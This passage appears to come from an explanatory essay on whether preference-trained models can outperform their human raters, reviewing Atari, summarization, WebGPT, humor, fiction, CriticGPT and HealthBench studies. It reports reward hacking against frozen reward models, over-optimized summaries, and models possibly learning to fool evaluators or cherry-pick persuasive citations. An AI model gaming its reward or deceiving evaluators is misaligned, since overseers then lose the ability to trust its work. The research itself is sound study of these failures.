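Consistent errors did more harm. In Pong and Breakout the contractors cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the model sometimes dropped the ball to get an easy hit after the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge they marked down clips in which the character died, although the game doesn't deduct points for dying, and the model became passive. They also favored clips in which the model seemed to be exploring in a particular direction, perhaps to encourage it, and the model got stuck repeating useless movements. More comparisons of the same kind would not have corrected these behaviors.

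Some models failed for reasons unrelated to the judge. Without the tester's recordings, models made no progress from comparisons in Montezuma's Revenge or Private Eye. In these games, a player has to explore a long way before anything good happens, so the models produced no good play for the judge to prefer.

Other failures came from the reward model. Ibarz and colleagues took a finished reward model from a successful run with the synthetic judge, stopped updating it, and trained a new player against it from scratch. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new player exploited loopholes that raised its predicted reward while its actual score collapsed, which is known as reward hacking. The comparisons used to train these reward models contained no human mistakes. The reward models had learned to score the kinds of play in those comparisons, and the new player found kinds they did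 not include.

When comparisons continued throughout training, the judge saw each new trick soon after it appeared and rated it lower. Scores still dipped at times, especially with noisy labels, but Ibarz and colleagues found lasting reward hacking only with frozen reward models. In a milder case from the 2017 experiments, a model trained only on early comparisons learned to avoid losing points in Pong but not to win any, and repeated the same rally indefinitely. Continued feedback corrects reward hacking when the judge can recognize the trick, which is usually easy in an Atari game.

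### Judges of a racing game

In a more recent experiment, a model did most of the judging. Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025, *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*) wanted to train a driver for the racing game Gran Turismo 7 that could compete with GT Sophy, an AI driver that outraces top human players. Experts had spent a long time refining the scoring rules used to train GT Sophy. Ma and colleagues instead had a language model write many candidate rules from a deliberately vague description of the task, and trained a separate driver on each of the more promising ones. A second model, which can interpret video, then compared every pair of drivers, and the researchers used a Bradley–Terry fit to its choices to identify the best. One of them watched that driver and wrote comments, which were added to the prompt for the next batch of rules.

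The resulting drivers were competitive with GT Sophy on one track with one car. The researcher and the video model only had to recognize good racing, not drive at that level, and the drivers got their skill from long practice in the simulator. This method differs from ordinary preference training because the comparisons were used to choose among scoring rules, and the drivers were trained with the chosen rule. The result is also mostly evidence about a model as judge, with a person in a supporting role.

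Writing a scoring rule is hard even for specialists who know what they want. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked 11 practitioners to set the eight weights of a scoring rule for Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft between two flags. All 11 had seen which clips an expert preferred. For five of them, models trained on the finished rule landed on the target 20% of the time on average, and the reported spread is consistent with one model always succeeding and the other four always failing. The other six also saw a running score of how well their rule agreed with the expert's choices, and their models reached 63%. The groups are tiny, but the difference suggests that an expert's choices between clips contain guidance that people struggle to put into numbers.

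### Is judging always easier?

Two of the researchers behind the 2017 method have argued that judging is easier than producing in almost every field. Paul Christiano wrote in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) that, in practical research and development, verification is "much, much easier than generation in virtually every domain". Jan Leike argued the point at greater length the same year in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach*, using everyday examples. Sports fans can tell who is winning and which moves are impressive, though few could play at that level. People who could not build a smartphone can compare two of them. Companies spend far less time judging their employees' work than the employees spend doing it, and Leike argues that promotions and firings would otherwise be close to random.

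Leike's most detailed example is NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. Writing a paper takes perhaps 1,000 hours, and four reviews together take about 12. Yet separate committees agreed on whether to accept a paper 77% of the time. Much of that agreement could arise by chance, because most papers are rejected. Two committees that each accepted a random quarter of the papers would still agree 62.5% of the time. Committees can also agree because they share a mistake. Leike's other figure, 94% agreement on accepting the highest-rated papers, is better evidence that reviewers notice real differences.

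He acknowledges exceptions. Signing your name is easier than telling whether a scrawl is your signature. Encrypting a picture of a dog is easy, but someone without the key can hardly tell whether a string of data is an encrypted picture of a dog.

John Wentworth, who works on AI alignment, thinks such exceptions are common and that the general claim rests on a biased sample. Many people take the claim from computer science, where most researchers believe that some problems in a class called NP are much harder to solve than to check. Roughly speaking, NP includes only problems whose solutions are easy to check. In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* (2022), he gives a counterexample outside NP. Writing a program that eventually stops is trivial, but no method can tell, for every possible program, whether it will stop.

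The first reply under his post compares this to asking for a pile of sand more than six inches high. A pile 6.0000001 inches high would be very hard to measure, but the customer can ask for a taller one. Similarly, someone who wants a program that stops can reject any program that doesn't obviously stop. Wentworth answered that this won't work against an adversary who looks for cases that seem fine but aren't. He argued that reviewing papers is easier than writing them only because nobody expects reviewers to catch every problem.

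Writing secure software is his best example of a task that can be harder to judge than to do. A programmer can stick to techniques she understands well, but a reviewer has to deal with whatever someone else wrote, and a single hidden flaw is enough to make the program unsafe. The reply conceded that checking arbitrary software for security is much harder than writing secure software. But people can usually confirm a flaw quickly once it has been pointed out, so reviewers could use AI systems to find flaws. Another commenter objected that confirming some flaws never shows that there are no more.

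Wentworth's *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024) extended the argument to ordinary shopping. He expects that if he researched a random object in his house in depth, he would usually find it worse than it should be in some way he had never thought to check. Manufacturers have little reason to fix what buyers don't notice. A commenter reported that learning more about popular products had mostly revealed clever features the commenter had missed, though neither the commenter nor Wentworth gave a count.

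Commenters on *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* pointed out that "verification is easier than generation" is a different claim from "verification is easy". Wentworth's refrigerator may have faults he can't detect, but he couldn't have built one himself. He replied that with dangerous AI systems, being unable to verify a single essential property is enough to cause disaster. That may be true, but the comparison between checking and building matters more for whether a model can exceed its raters. Raters who overlook some faults can still train a model to do better work than their own, though the model will probably keep the faults they overlook.

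Training can also make judging harder over time. A commenter on *A minimal viable product for alignment*, another of Leike's posts, objected that a system optimized to look good to a reviewer has an incentive to fool that reviewer, and that evaluation then loses its advantage. Leike partly agrees. He expects models to learn to fool human evaluators at some point, and notes that inputs designed to deceive may be much harder to judge than ordinary ones. He also leaves open how much easier it is to judge work than to produce it when the reviewer can't test it. Anyone can watch a robot land on its feet, but a reviewer who suspects that a program contains hidden malicious code can't safely run it. In that case, Leike says, rewriting the program from scratch might be easier than finding the flaw.

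## Do preference-trained models write better than people?

By 2020, preference-trained models were beating ordinary human text at one short practical task, summarizing. The answer is less settled for fiction and jokes, because expert and general readers often disagree about which text is better. Stories have no score as the game Enduro does, so nearly all the evidence consists of people choosing between texts. The results therefore depend heavily on who wrote the human texts and who chose between them.

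### Summaries of Reddit posts

The first clear case in language came from OpenAI. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained models to summarize posts from Reddit, a discussion site where people often end long posts with a short summary headed "TL;DR" (too long; didn't read). About two-thirds of the posts were about relationships. The researchers started with models trained to imitate the posters' summaries. Paid labelers then made 64,832 comparisons between summaries, and the researchers fitted a reward model to these comparisons. They trained the summarizing models against the reward model, with a KL penalty to limit how far they moved from the imitation models.

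Labelers then compared the models' summaries with the posters' own. They preferred the summaries of a preference-trained model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) 61% of the time. They preferred those of a model ten times that size, which had only imitated the posters, 43% of the time. That is unsurprising, because an imitator should win about half the time at best, unless it cancels out some of the posters' stray mistakes. Preference training took the much smaller model past half.

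A preference-trained model with 6.7 billion parameters won about 70% of the time, partly because its summaries were longer. Summaries could have at most 48 tokens (words or pieces of words), and the models had learned to use most of them, which lets a summary cover more. To correct for this, Stiennon and colleagues fitted a formula that predicted the labelers' choices from each summary's source and the ratio of the two lengths, then set the lengths equal. After this correction, the model still won about 65% of the time.

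Labelers also graded summaries from 1 to 7. They gave the top overall mark to 45% of the larger model's summaries, compared with 23% of the posters' and 20% of those from an imitating model of the same size. The larger model gained most on coverage. For example, one poster wanted tips for a first date at the beach. His own summary said he was terrified and asked what to bring and do. The model's summary added that the date was the next day and that they would be cycling there.

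### How reliable were the labelers?

In an earlier project, labelers liked summaries that the researchers considered fairly poor, so Stiennon and colleagues took much more care with the labeling. They gave new labelers practice comparisons with immediate feedback, answered questions in a shared chat room, and fired the lowest performers. Labelers also wrote down what they thought each summary meant before reading the post, because ambiguity in a summary is easy to miss once you know what the post says.

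On one set of summary comparisons, labelers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time (±2 percentage points), and the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time (±4). Given the margins of error, the two rates are about the same. They measure agreement rather than accuracy, because the researchers defined a good summary by their own judgment. When the researchers discussed the comparisons with each other, they agreed about 95% of the time. This suggests that much of their disagreement came from one of them overlooking something, although people can also talk each other into agreeing.

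Random errors could account for most of the disagreement among labelers. Any two labelers agreed 72% of the time. If one summary in each pair was better and the labelers' errors were independent, each labeler must have been right about 83% of the time. A majority of three would then be right 92% of the time and would agree with an equally accurate researcher 78% of the time. The measured agreement with researchers was 77% for majorities of three and 72% for single labelers. But this calculation can't detect mistakes that labelers and researchers had in common.

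Labelers also recorded how confident they were in each choice. Dropping the low-confidence labels made the reward model less accurate, and dropping the labelers with the lowest agreement rates didn't help either. This makes sense if unsure labelers are still right more often than not. A label that is right 60% of the time carries only about a tenth as much information as one that is right 80% of the time, but a reward model can learn something from thousands of these weak labels.

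The reward model had learned a stronger bias toward longer summaries than its raters had. The researchers had labelers make small edits that improved a summary. The larger reward model scored the edited version higher 83% of the time, and a separate group of people preferred it 84% of the time. When the edit made the summary shorter, those figures fell to 63% for the reward model and 76% for people.

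Stiennon and colleagues also tested the effect of training too heavily against a reward model, known as reward over-optimization. They trained a series of models against an earlier reward model, some with a strong KL penalty and some with a weak one. Light training produced summaries that labelers liked better. With heavier training, the reward model predicted further improvement while labelers' preference fell, and eventually higher scores went with worse summaries. The final 6.7-billion-parameter model had a KL divergence of 14 from its starting point, while one of the overtrained models reached 250. The good results depended on stopping training in time, which was possible because labelers could still see that the overtrained summaries were bad.

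### The posters were not trying to win

Cunningham doubted that the human summarizers in this experiment were working to the raters' rubric, and the details support him. The labelers judged how well a summary would inform someone who couldn't see the post. A Reddit poster writes a TL;DR for people who have the whole post in front of them, and may be more interested in getting a laugh or an answer. The researchers had removed very short summaries and some profane ones, but the rest were still whatever people had happened to write.

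The same paper shows how weak such a baseline can be. For news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, the standard human summaries are the "highlights" published on the news sites. Labelers preferred the article's first three sentences to these highlights. The researchers looked at 20 cases in which that preference was strong. In 13 of them, the highlights left out a key point, often because the editors assumed that readers had seen the headline. In 10, the highlights included information that wasn't in the article. Beating the highlights is therefore weak evidence that a model would beat a person who was asked to summarize the article.

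Stiennon and colleagues never had their labelers write summaries to compare with the model's. They considered having them write enough to train a rival model, but decided it would cost too much. A few hundred summaries for a test would have cost far less. A fair test would ask the labelers to summarize the same posts under the same rubric and length limit, with plenty of time and a bonus for each win. Other labelers would then compare these summaries with the model's without knowing which was which. Outside readers should repeat the comparison, because the model was trained on the labelers' preferences. The results should also include a separate win rate for the best labeler.

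The result can change considerably with how much effort people make and which of their ideas are counted. Cunningham describes an experiment that paid people recruited online £2 to spend about 13 minutes proposing creative uses for everyday objects such as a rope or a pencil. GPT-4's ideas scored perhaps one standard deviation above the human average, but the gap was smaller when only each person's best idea was counted.

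### Writers who were also judges

OpenAI came closer to a fair test the following year. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021), in *WebGPT*, taught versions of the language model GPT-3 to answer questions by searching the web through a text-only browser. Nearly all the questions came from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. The researchers hired 56 contractors, most with a university degree. The contractors wrote about 6,000 answers using the same browser, at around 15 minutes each, and made about 21,500 comparisons between answers from models, at around 10 minutes each. The instructions for both jobs emphasized very similar criteria, so the writers knew what the judges would look for.

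The best model first learned to imitate the contractors. For each new question it wrote 64 answers, and a reward model trained on the comparisons picked one. The contractors preferred the chosen answer to a contractor's answer 56% of the time. Choosing among finished answers differs slightly from training on the reward, but it uses the raters' comparisons for the same purpose. It also worked better here, beating a model that only imitated the contractors 68% of the time, compared with 58% for a model trained against the reward model.

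These figures allow a rough estimate of how much the contractors' judgments improved the model. If the Bradley–Terry formula holds across the three kinds of answer, the plain imitator would have won only about 37% of comparisons with the contractors. Training on their judgments would then have taken the model's answers from clearly worse than the contractors' own to slightly better.

The same model beat the top-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time. The difference between 69% and 56% is only a rough guide to how much a model's win rate can rise when the human writers are unmotivated, because the Reddit comparison also used new judges, shorter instructions and answers without references.

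*WebGPT* still doesn't test the model against the raters' best work. Five of the contractors supplied about half of the data, and the 56% win rate is against the whole mix of answers, not just the strongest writer's. The model also had 64 attempts at each question, and a contractor who could write several answers and submit the best might well have won.

The contractors were not checking the truth of the answers, either. The researchers thought that independent research would be difficult and subjective, so they asked the contractors only whether a reliable source or common knowledge supported each claim. Nakano and colleagues warn that this rewards a model for cherry-picking references that raters will find convincing, and that citations make its answers look more authoritative. (Raters tend to favor assertive text in any case.)

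The model also answered questions from TruthfulQA, a set of short questions built around popular misconceptions. Its answers were true 75% of the time, but both true and informative only 54% of the time. It did better than GPT-3 and worse than people. So a model that could write explanations its raters preferred to their own was still less reliable than people on questions designed to catch common mistakes.

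### The funniest of five thousand

Readers of *The New Yorker* compete every week to write the best caption for a cartoon, and other readers rate the entries online. In *Humor in AI*, Zhang, Jain and colleagues (2024) assembled eight years of these ratings. The dataset has more than 250 million ratings on over 2.2 million captions, thousands of times as many judgments as Stiennon and colleagues had.

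When crowd workers compared captions by Claude 3 Opus, then one of the best models, with captions from the human top ten, they preferred the model's 34% of the time. A former *New Yorker* editor preferred them 1.6% of the time. But a typical contest drew more than 5,000 captions, and different people win each week, so the top ten is close to Cunningham's super-strong standard. A model can fall short of it and still be funnier than most entrants.

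The researchers also used the ratings for preference training, with both a reward model and direct preference optimization, but the gains were weak. Even a huge number of judgments did not produce a winning caption writer, possibly because the starting model almost never wrote a winning caption, which would have left the training with little to reinforce.

Models have been easier to train to judge captions than to write them. In *Bridging the Creativity Understanding Gap* (2025), a model picked the higher-ranked of two captions 82.4% of the time, compared with 67% for the previous best. Training on the crowd's preferences helped a lot, while prompting the model to act as different kinds of reader made little difference. Five well-known cartoonists, editors and podcast hosts judged 100 pairs for comparison. The model matched the experts overall and scored slightly below the best of them, Bob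 Mankoff, who started the contest when he was The New Yorker's cartoon editor.

The right answer in this test was whichever caption the crowd had ranked higher. An expert with more demanding taste would lose points for disagreeing with the crowd, while the model had trained on the opinions that determined the answers. The result shows that a model can roughly match experienced professionals at predicting what a crowd will find funny, but not that it has a better sense of humor than the crowd.

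### Fiction

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) reports the most careful blind comparison of fiction, which also comes closest to the fair test described above. Writers from leading American creative writing programs wrote passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 celebrated authors, including Han Kang, Salman Rushdie and Margaret Atwood. Three 2024 chatbots, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, got the same instructions. The judges were 28 readers with a Master of Fine Arts (MFA), the highest degree in the field, and 516 college-educated general readers. The MFA writers also judged, but never their own passages.

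In a second round, the researchers trained ChatGPT further on the complete works of each of 30 authors and repeated the comparison. The table shows how often each group picked the AI text, alongside the results of the caption study.

| AI text compared with human text | General readers or crowd workers | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Cartoon captions, against the human top ten | 34% | 1.6% |
| Fiction by prompted chatbots: writing quality | 57% | 27% |
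| Fiction by prompted chatbots: match to the author's style | 51% | 29% |
| Fiction after training on the author's books: writing quality | 70% | 58% |
| Fiction after training on the author's books: match to the author's style | 80% | 74% |

The figures for prompted chatbots are converted from odds ratios, which can make the margins look larger than they were. For writing quality, the experts' odds ratio was 0.13, which means they chose the AI text about 27% of the time. The ratio divides the odds of picking the AI text by the odds of picking the human one, so it is the square of the ordinary odds. Reading it as ordinary odds would wrongly suggest that the AI text won only about one time in nine.

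On quality, general readers preferred prompted chatbots' prose, while trained writers clearly preferred their colleagues'. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) counted majority verdicts instead of individual votes and found an even wider split. Experts preferred the human writer in about 83% of 150 pairs, while lay readers did so in 44%.

Earlier studies show a similar split between expert and average readers. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) lists two studies in which literary experts compared AI texts with those of professional writers, and both times they judged the professionals' work better. In two others, average readers judged the AI texts better, in one case against canonical authors such as Shakespeare. The paper's own analysis found one group of readers, mostly lay people, who cared most about readability and rich language.

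The experts in the study by Chakrabarty and colleagues seem to have reacted partly to clichés. The more confidently a detection program identified a prompted passage as machine-written, the less the experts liked it, and the density of clichés explained about 16% of that effect. General readers didn't mark such passages down. They also hardly agreed with one another about writing quality, scoring 0.08 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The experts scored 0.41. Their higher agreement makes it more likely that they were responding to something real in the text, although they may also have learned the same tastes in similar writing programs.

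The raters in preference training are often crowd workers, who probably have more in common with the study's general readers than with trained writers. If they don't mind clichés, training on their choices won't teach a model to avoid them. The model could then learn to write prose that its raters prefer to human work but that a trained writer finds worse. The study doesn't establish where the chatbots' clichés came from, so the clichés may predate preference training.

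Training on an author's books removed most of the telltale style. The detection program flagged 97% of the prompted passages and 3% of those written after this training, and the trained writers now preferred the AI text. They were comparing it with work by people with the same training, written to the same brief, so by their own judgment the model had surpassed writers like them at this task. But the extra training taught the model to imitate Nobel and Booker Prize winners, who presumably write better than the people in the experiment. The expert judges preferred the AI text only after this imitation, not after the chatbots' earlier training alone, which is some evidence against the conjecture in *Llama 2* that models owe their good writing to preference training.

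Two other recent comparisons relied on general readers, and AI did well in both. In August 2025 the fantasy novelist Mark Lawrence posted eight stories of about 350 words on his blog, some written by AI and the rest by him, Robin Hobb, Janny Wurts and Christian Cameron. Lawrence (2025) estimates that the four have sold around 15 million books between them. According to PC Gamer's *Oh great, readers preferred AI-written short stories*, voters could not reliably identify the AI-written stories and preferred them to the human ones. The voters were self-selected, and the four writers are known for long novels, so the format did not suit their strengths.

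Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University ran a larger experiment, *Bot or not*, published in 2026. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, 1,682 adults each read one of six short stories, three by people and three by ChatGPT. Readers tended to rate the ChatGPT stories higher. With only three stories on each side, the result may depend heavily on which stories the researchers chose. The researchers also varied what they told readers about the author, sometimes falsely, and people rated the same story higher when they believed a person had written it. That is a good reason not to tell raters who wrote the texts they are comparing.

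All of these texts are short. Chakrabarty and colleagues thought that the models they studied could not sustain a plot over thousands of words, but that later models would. Lawrence was confident that people would beat models in every comparison of 20,000-word novellas. He didn't test this because he doubted that enough people would read eight novellas or that busy authors would write them for an experiment.

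## Do they outperform experts at code review and medical advice?

Code review and diagnosis allow firmer tests than fiction does because their answers can be right or wrong regardless of how well they read. In code review, a model trained on contractors' ratings caught more planted bugs than contractors from the same pool. In medicine, recent models have mostly scored higher than physicians in written and simulated tests, but those physicians were not the models' raters.

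### CriticGPT

CriticGPT is a version of GPT-4 that McAleese and colleagues trained to review code. It takes a programming question and an answer, then quotes parts of the answer and writes comments on what is wrong with them. In one example, ChatGPT had written a function that should open files only inside a folder called /safedir. The function checked whether the file's full path began with "/safedir". CriticGPT wrote that a user could get around this check with a similar folder name, since a path like /safedir-private also begins with "/safedir".

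CriticGPT went through ordinary preference training, in which contractors compared several critiques of the same code. In most tests, a search also generated 28 candidate critiques and picked one based on its reward score plus a bonus for the number of passages it commented on.

The human critiques came from the pool of contractors who rated answers for ChatGPT's training. These contractors reported a median of five years' experience with Python and typically spent about fifty minutes on a review. They could run the code, consult manuals and decline tasks, though they declined only 4%. Contractors then compared the critiques without knowing who or what had written them, and nobody rated their own.

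The contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to those written by people 63% of the time for naturally occurring bugs, which ChatGPT had made and an earlier rater had caught. For bugs that contractors had planted, the figure was more than 80%. CriticGPT also caught substantially more of the planted bugs than people did. This result is the most informative because the graders had a description of each bug and only had to check whether the critique mentioned it.

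The experiment is close to a clean test of the ceiling argument because the same pool of people supplied the ratings and competed against the model. But these contractors were a modest standard to beat. McAleese and colleagues think some people could surely outperform the model, and they describe the contractors as representative of those they used, not as the best available. They attribute the contractors' results mainly to shorter reviews, then to gaps in their knowledge of particular programming libraries, and then to the difficulty of the bugs. A bonus for each bug found might have led the contractors to write longer reviews and reduced the model's lead.

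### Why the contractors planted bugs

Raters may be unable to check an obscure complaint about someone else's code, and they may not notice a serious bug that every critique missed. McAleese and colleagues avoided both problems by having contractors insert subtle bugs into ChatGPT's answers, then describe each bug as if they had caught it in a review. To make sure the bugs were hard to find, the contractors also checked that an AI critic missed each one in at least one of three attempts.

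The same contractor then ranked three critiques by models, along with her own description of the bug. Suppose she would find only three in ten such bugs in other people's code. Because she planted this one herself, she can nearly always recognize a critique that catches it. Planting the bug makes her a better judge of critiques of that piece of code without making her better at finding bugs.

A rater who overlooks a wrong drug dose can't teach a model to spot it. One way around this is for raters to insert errors themselves, so that they know what the model should find.

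Planting bugs in the code seems to have helped a great deal. Contractors agreed more often about which critique was better when they had a description of a known bug. Critics trained only on unmodified code did much worse, although GPT-4 rather than people graded that comparison. McAleese and colleagues suspect that the contractors' disagreements about unmodified code produced a worse reward model.

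The method can only teach a model about the kinds of bugs that people think to plant. CriticGPT learned not to mention many types of error that were rare among the planted bugs. On natural bugs, the version without the search was sometimes less thorough than ordinary ChatGPT.

### How much did the critic training add?

Ordinary ChatGPT, when prompted to write critiques, already beat the contractors on planted bugs. ChatGPT was also preference-trained, with raters from the same pool, so this result doesn't show that preference training was unnecessary. ChatGPT and the specially trained model started from the same pretrained checkpoint, so the difference between them shows what the specialized training added.

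McAleese and colleagues trained critics of several sizes and estimated that ChatGPT would need about 30 times as much pretraining compute to catch as many planted bugs as CriticGPT did without the search. They call this estimate a naive extrapolation, and it applies only to bugs like those in the training data.

On naturally occurring bugs, CriticGPT won 62.8% of its comparisons against contractors and 62.7% against ChatGPT. If the Bradley–Terry formula holds across the three, ChatGPT and the contractors were about equal on these bugs, and CriticGPT's whole lead over the contractors came from the critic training and the search.

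CriticGPT also invented bugs and raised trivial complaints more often than the contractors did, though less often than ChatGPT. In the /safedir example, it objected that the function opened files only for reading, which is not really a fault. A reviewer who objects to every line will catch every bug, so we can't judge who reviews better by the number of bugs caught alone. The overall ratings are somewhat reassuring, because contractors were instructed to favor critiques that were accurate and concise as well as thorough.

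In another test, contractors edited CriticGPT's critiques. Other contractors preferred the edited critiques to unaided human ones 60% of the time, about as often as they preferred CriticGPT's unedited critiques to the human ones. The edited critiques were no more thorough than the model's own, but they contained fewer false or trivial complaints. The editors often deleted the model's comments and less often added new ones, so they contributed mostly by judging the model's work.

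McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that a first rater had called flawless, most of which had nothing to do with code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, contractors who read the critique said 24% of the time that the problem substantially lowered their rating. When a second contractor rated "flawless" answers without a critique, 6% got a similarly poor rating. Some of the difference may come from CriticGPT picking out the worse answers, or from critiques that were convincing but wrong.

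Comments from an early AI critic made no significant difference when contractors judged harder code. The contractors had 20 minutes to decide which of two solutions to a competition problem would pass its tests, and they could not run either one. The researchers had sampled many solutions to find ones that worked, and they suspect that a single critique used too little computation to find the flaws in the others.

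### Code review in 2026

CriticGPT reviewed short snippets, but its successors can read an entire project and run the code. OpenAI trained such a reviewer as part of its GPT-5-Codex models and reports that both abilities help it find more bugs with fewer false alarms. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, 2025), a talk by one of CriticGPT's developers, reported that the reviewer checks every pull request (a proposed change to a program) inside OpenAI and that more than 80% of developers' reactions are positive. According to ZenML's *Deploying Agentic Code Review at Scale with GPT-5 Codex* (2025), programmers at OpenAI changed their code in response to 52.7% of the reviewer's comments.

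Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports that the company's similar tool finds problems in 84% of changes longer than 1,000 lines, and that engineers mark fewer than 1% of its findings as incorrect. InfoQ (2026) adds that the share of Anthropic's pull requests with substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54% after the company adopted the tool. Approving changes remains a job for people.

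These figures suggest that programmers find the comments useful, but they don't measure how many bugs the tools miss. An engineer can also ignore a finding without marking it as incorrect. To show that the tools review code better than people, someone would have to test both on the same code with known bugs, as McAleese and colleagues did.

AI is doing a growing share of code review. *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that in projects that adopted AI reviewers gradually, earlier language models took part in 8% of pull requests on average, and newer AI agents in 36%. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that AI agents made 77% of the suggestions in 113,684 review conversations that suggested specific code.

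Human reviewers may also be paying less attention to each line. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that in open-source AI research projects, human comments per thousand lines had fallen by June 2026 to 36% of their early-2024 rate on changes that used AI, and to 46% on other changes. Over roughly the same period, the amount of code submitted by the typical regular contributor nearly tripled. If the number of comments had stayed the same while the code nearly tripled, the rate would have fallen to about 35%. A model that outperforms a reviewer with that workload might still do worse than a reviewer who has fifty minutes for a short program.

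### HealthBench

In HealthBench, a medical test that OpenAI published in 2025, the judge also receives grading criteria in advance. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for HealthBench's 5,000 conversations, with a median of 11 per conversation. The judge is a language model, GPT-4.1, which checks which criteria an answer meets.

Suppose a parent asks about a feverish six-week-old baby. The criteria might award 10 points for sending the family to emergency care, 5 for asking about other symptoms and 5 for explaining how to take a temperature. An answer that only says to go to the emergency department immediately would get 10 of the 20 points, though it might serve the baby just as well as a longer answer that covers everything and gets all 20.

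OpenAI also had physicians write answers, some on their own and some by editing answers from models. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that unaided physicians scored lower than models from September 2024, but that physicians could raise those models' scores by editing their answers. The April 2025 models also outscored unaided physicians, and editing the models' answers no longer raised the scores. The editing result is stronger evidence of the models' competence than the physicians' lower unaided scores, because a physician who edits an answer can keep everything good in it.

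OpenAI acknowledges that doctors don't usually answer medical questions in the style of a chatbot. Like the people who summarized their own Reddit posts, the physicians may have been doing a different task from the one the criteria rewarded. A physician who leaves out something she considers obvious loses the same points as one who doesn't know it.

The models have kept improving on this test. GPT-4o, from 2024, scored 32 out of 100, and OpenAI's o3 reached 60 the following year. OpenAI later reported 67 for the reasoning version of GPT-5.

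### Physicians with unlimited time

OpenAI's HealthBench Professional, published in April 2026, set a harder standard. It has 525 tasks of the kind clinicians bring to a chatbot. For each task, a physician with relevant specialist knowledge wrote an answer with no time limit. The physicians could use the internet and medical databases, but not AI.

The table combines figures from The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* and OpenMFM's *HealthBench Professional* (2026). ChatGPT for Clinicians is a workspace for medical professionals that runs on GPT-5.4 and can search the medical literature.

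| Task | ChatGPT for Clinicians | GPT-5.4 alone | Physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 59.0 | 48.1 | 43.7 |
| Advice on patients' care | 51.0 | about 51 | 42.7 |
| Writing and documentation | 64.1 | 34.6 | 32.1 |
| Medical research | 67.0 | 58.1 | 56.3 |

Most of the overall lead comes from the workspace. GPT-5.4 alone beat the physicians by 4.4 points, and the workspace added another 10.9. In writing and documentation, the workspace raised the same model's score by almost 30 points. That gain probably comes more from tools and instructions than from medical knowledge, and physicians might also have scored higher with clearer instructions about what a document should contain.

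Advice on patients' care is the category closest to medical judgment. GPT-5.4 scored about 8 points higher than the physicians in this category, even without the workspace. The statistical evidence is weaker here than in the other two categories. If ChatGPT for Clinicians and the physicians were equally good at giving such advice, a gap at least as large as the one observed between them would still appear about one time in forty.

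The choice of tasks probably put the models at a disadvantage. About a third of the tasks came from physicians looking for the models' weaknesses, and the test overrepresents difficult cases by a factor of about 3.5. On typical tasks from ordinary use, ChatGPT for Clinicians scored 69.0 and the physicians scored 55.7. OpenMFM reports a statistical tie on difficult tasks from ordinary use.

OpenAI built the test, tested its own models on it and used GPT-5.4 to grade the answers, including GPT-5.4's own. A model may favor answers that resemble its own. Other companies' models are less exposed to this problem, and their scores are closer to the physicians' 43.7. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 scored 47.0, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 43.8 and xAI's Grok 4.2 36.1. But OpenAI chose the difficult cases based on how its own models performed, so comparisons between companies are also hard to interpret.

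### Errors that the criteria miss

On the original HealthBench, the GPT-4.1 grader agreed with physicians about as often as physicians agreed with each other. This suggests that its grading is reasonable, but it doesn't show that the criteria cover the most important errors.

In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this by planting errors in medical answers, much as the contractors had planted bugs in code. A language model inserted one error at a time, such as a wrong dose or a missed drug interaction, and left the rest of the answer alone. Twelve clinical reviewers checked a sample of 117 pairs and judged 80% of the errors serious enough to change a diagnosis or treatment.

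The researchers then scored the original and altered answers by each test's own criteria. They calculated the share of pairs in which the original scored higher, counting ties as half, so guessing would give 0.5. The share was 0.599 on HealthBench and close to 0.5 on HealthBench Professional. Ties were the most common outcome. One altered answer recommended a hundred times the safe dose and scored practically the same as the original.

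HealthBench Professional averages only about two criteria per question, while HealthBench has more than eleven, so most of the facts in an answer go unchecked. When Farrow and colleagues repeated the HealthBench test with two other models as graders, ties were still the most common outcome. This suggests the main problem was the criteria rather than the grader.

In a separate test with answers already known to be right or wrong, criteria that named specific facts helped graders the most. On the hardest errors, graders scored 0.792 with these criteria. Without them, the score fell to 0.662 and ties rose from under 4% to 39%. Knowing which bug to look for had helped the CriticGPT raters in the same way.

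These gaps in the criteria apply to physicians' answers too, so they don't automatically favor the models. The scores exaggerate the models' lead if models make more unlisted errors than physicians do and understate it if they make fewer, but we can't tell from HealthBench which is true.

One possible remedy is to search for evidence on each claim. Farrow and colleagues used this method on pairs that had tied and flagged about 78% of the planted errors. But it also flagged claims in 55% of the original answers, and nobody has established how many of those claims were real errors.

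### Blinded raters and known diagnoses

In *Bridging the Post-discharge Gap* (2026), physicians rated 85 sets of answers to questions from discharged patients without knowing who had written each answer. They rated every version of the AI system above the physicians who had answered the same questions. The AI system's lead was narrow in accuracy and larger in completeness.

*A bilingual AI audiologist built through rubric-guided closed-loop engineering outperforms human audiologists* (2026) compared whole consultations about hearing problems by an AI system and a human audiologist. Four blinded audiologists scored the AI higher in all 58 simulated cases. The developers attribute its advantage to more structured and patient-centered consultations. However, they had used a rubric to build the system and the raters used a 21-item rubric to judge it, which may have favored the AI.

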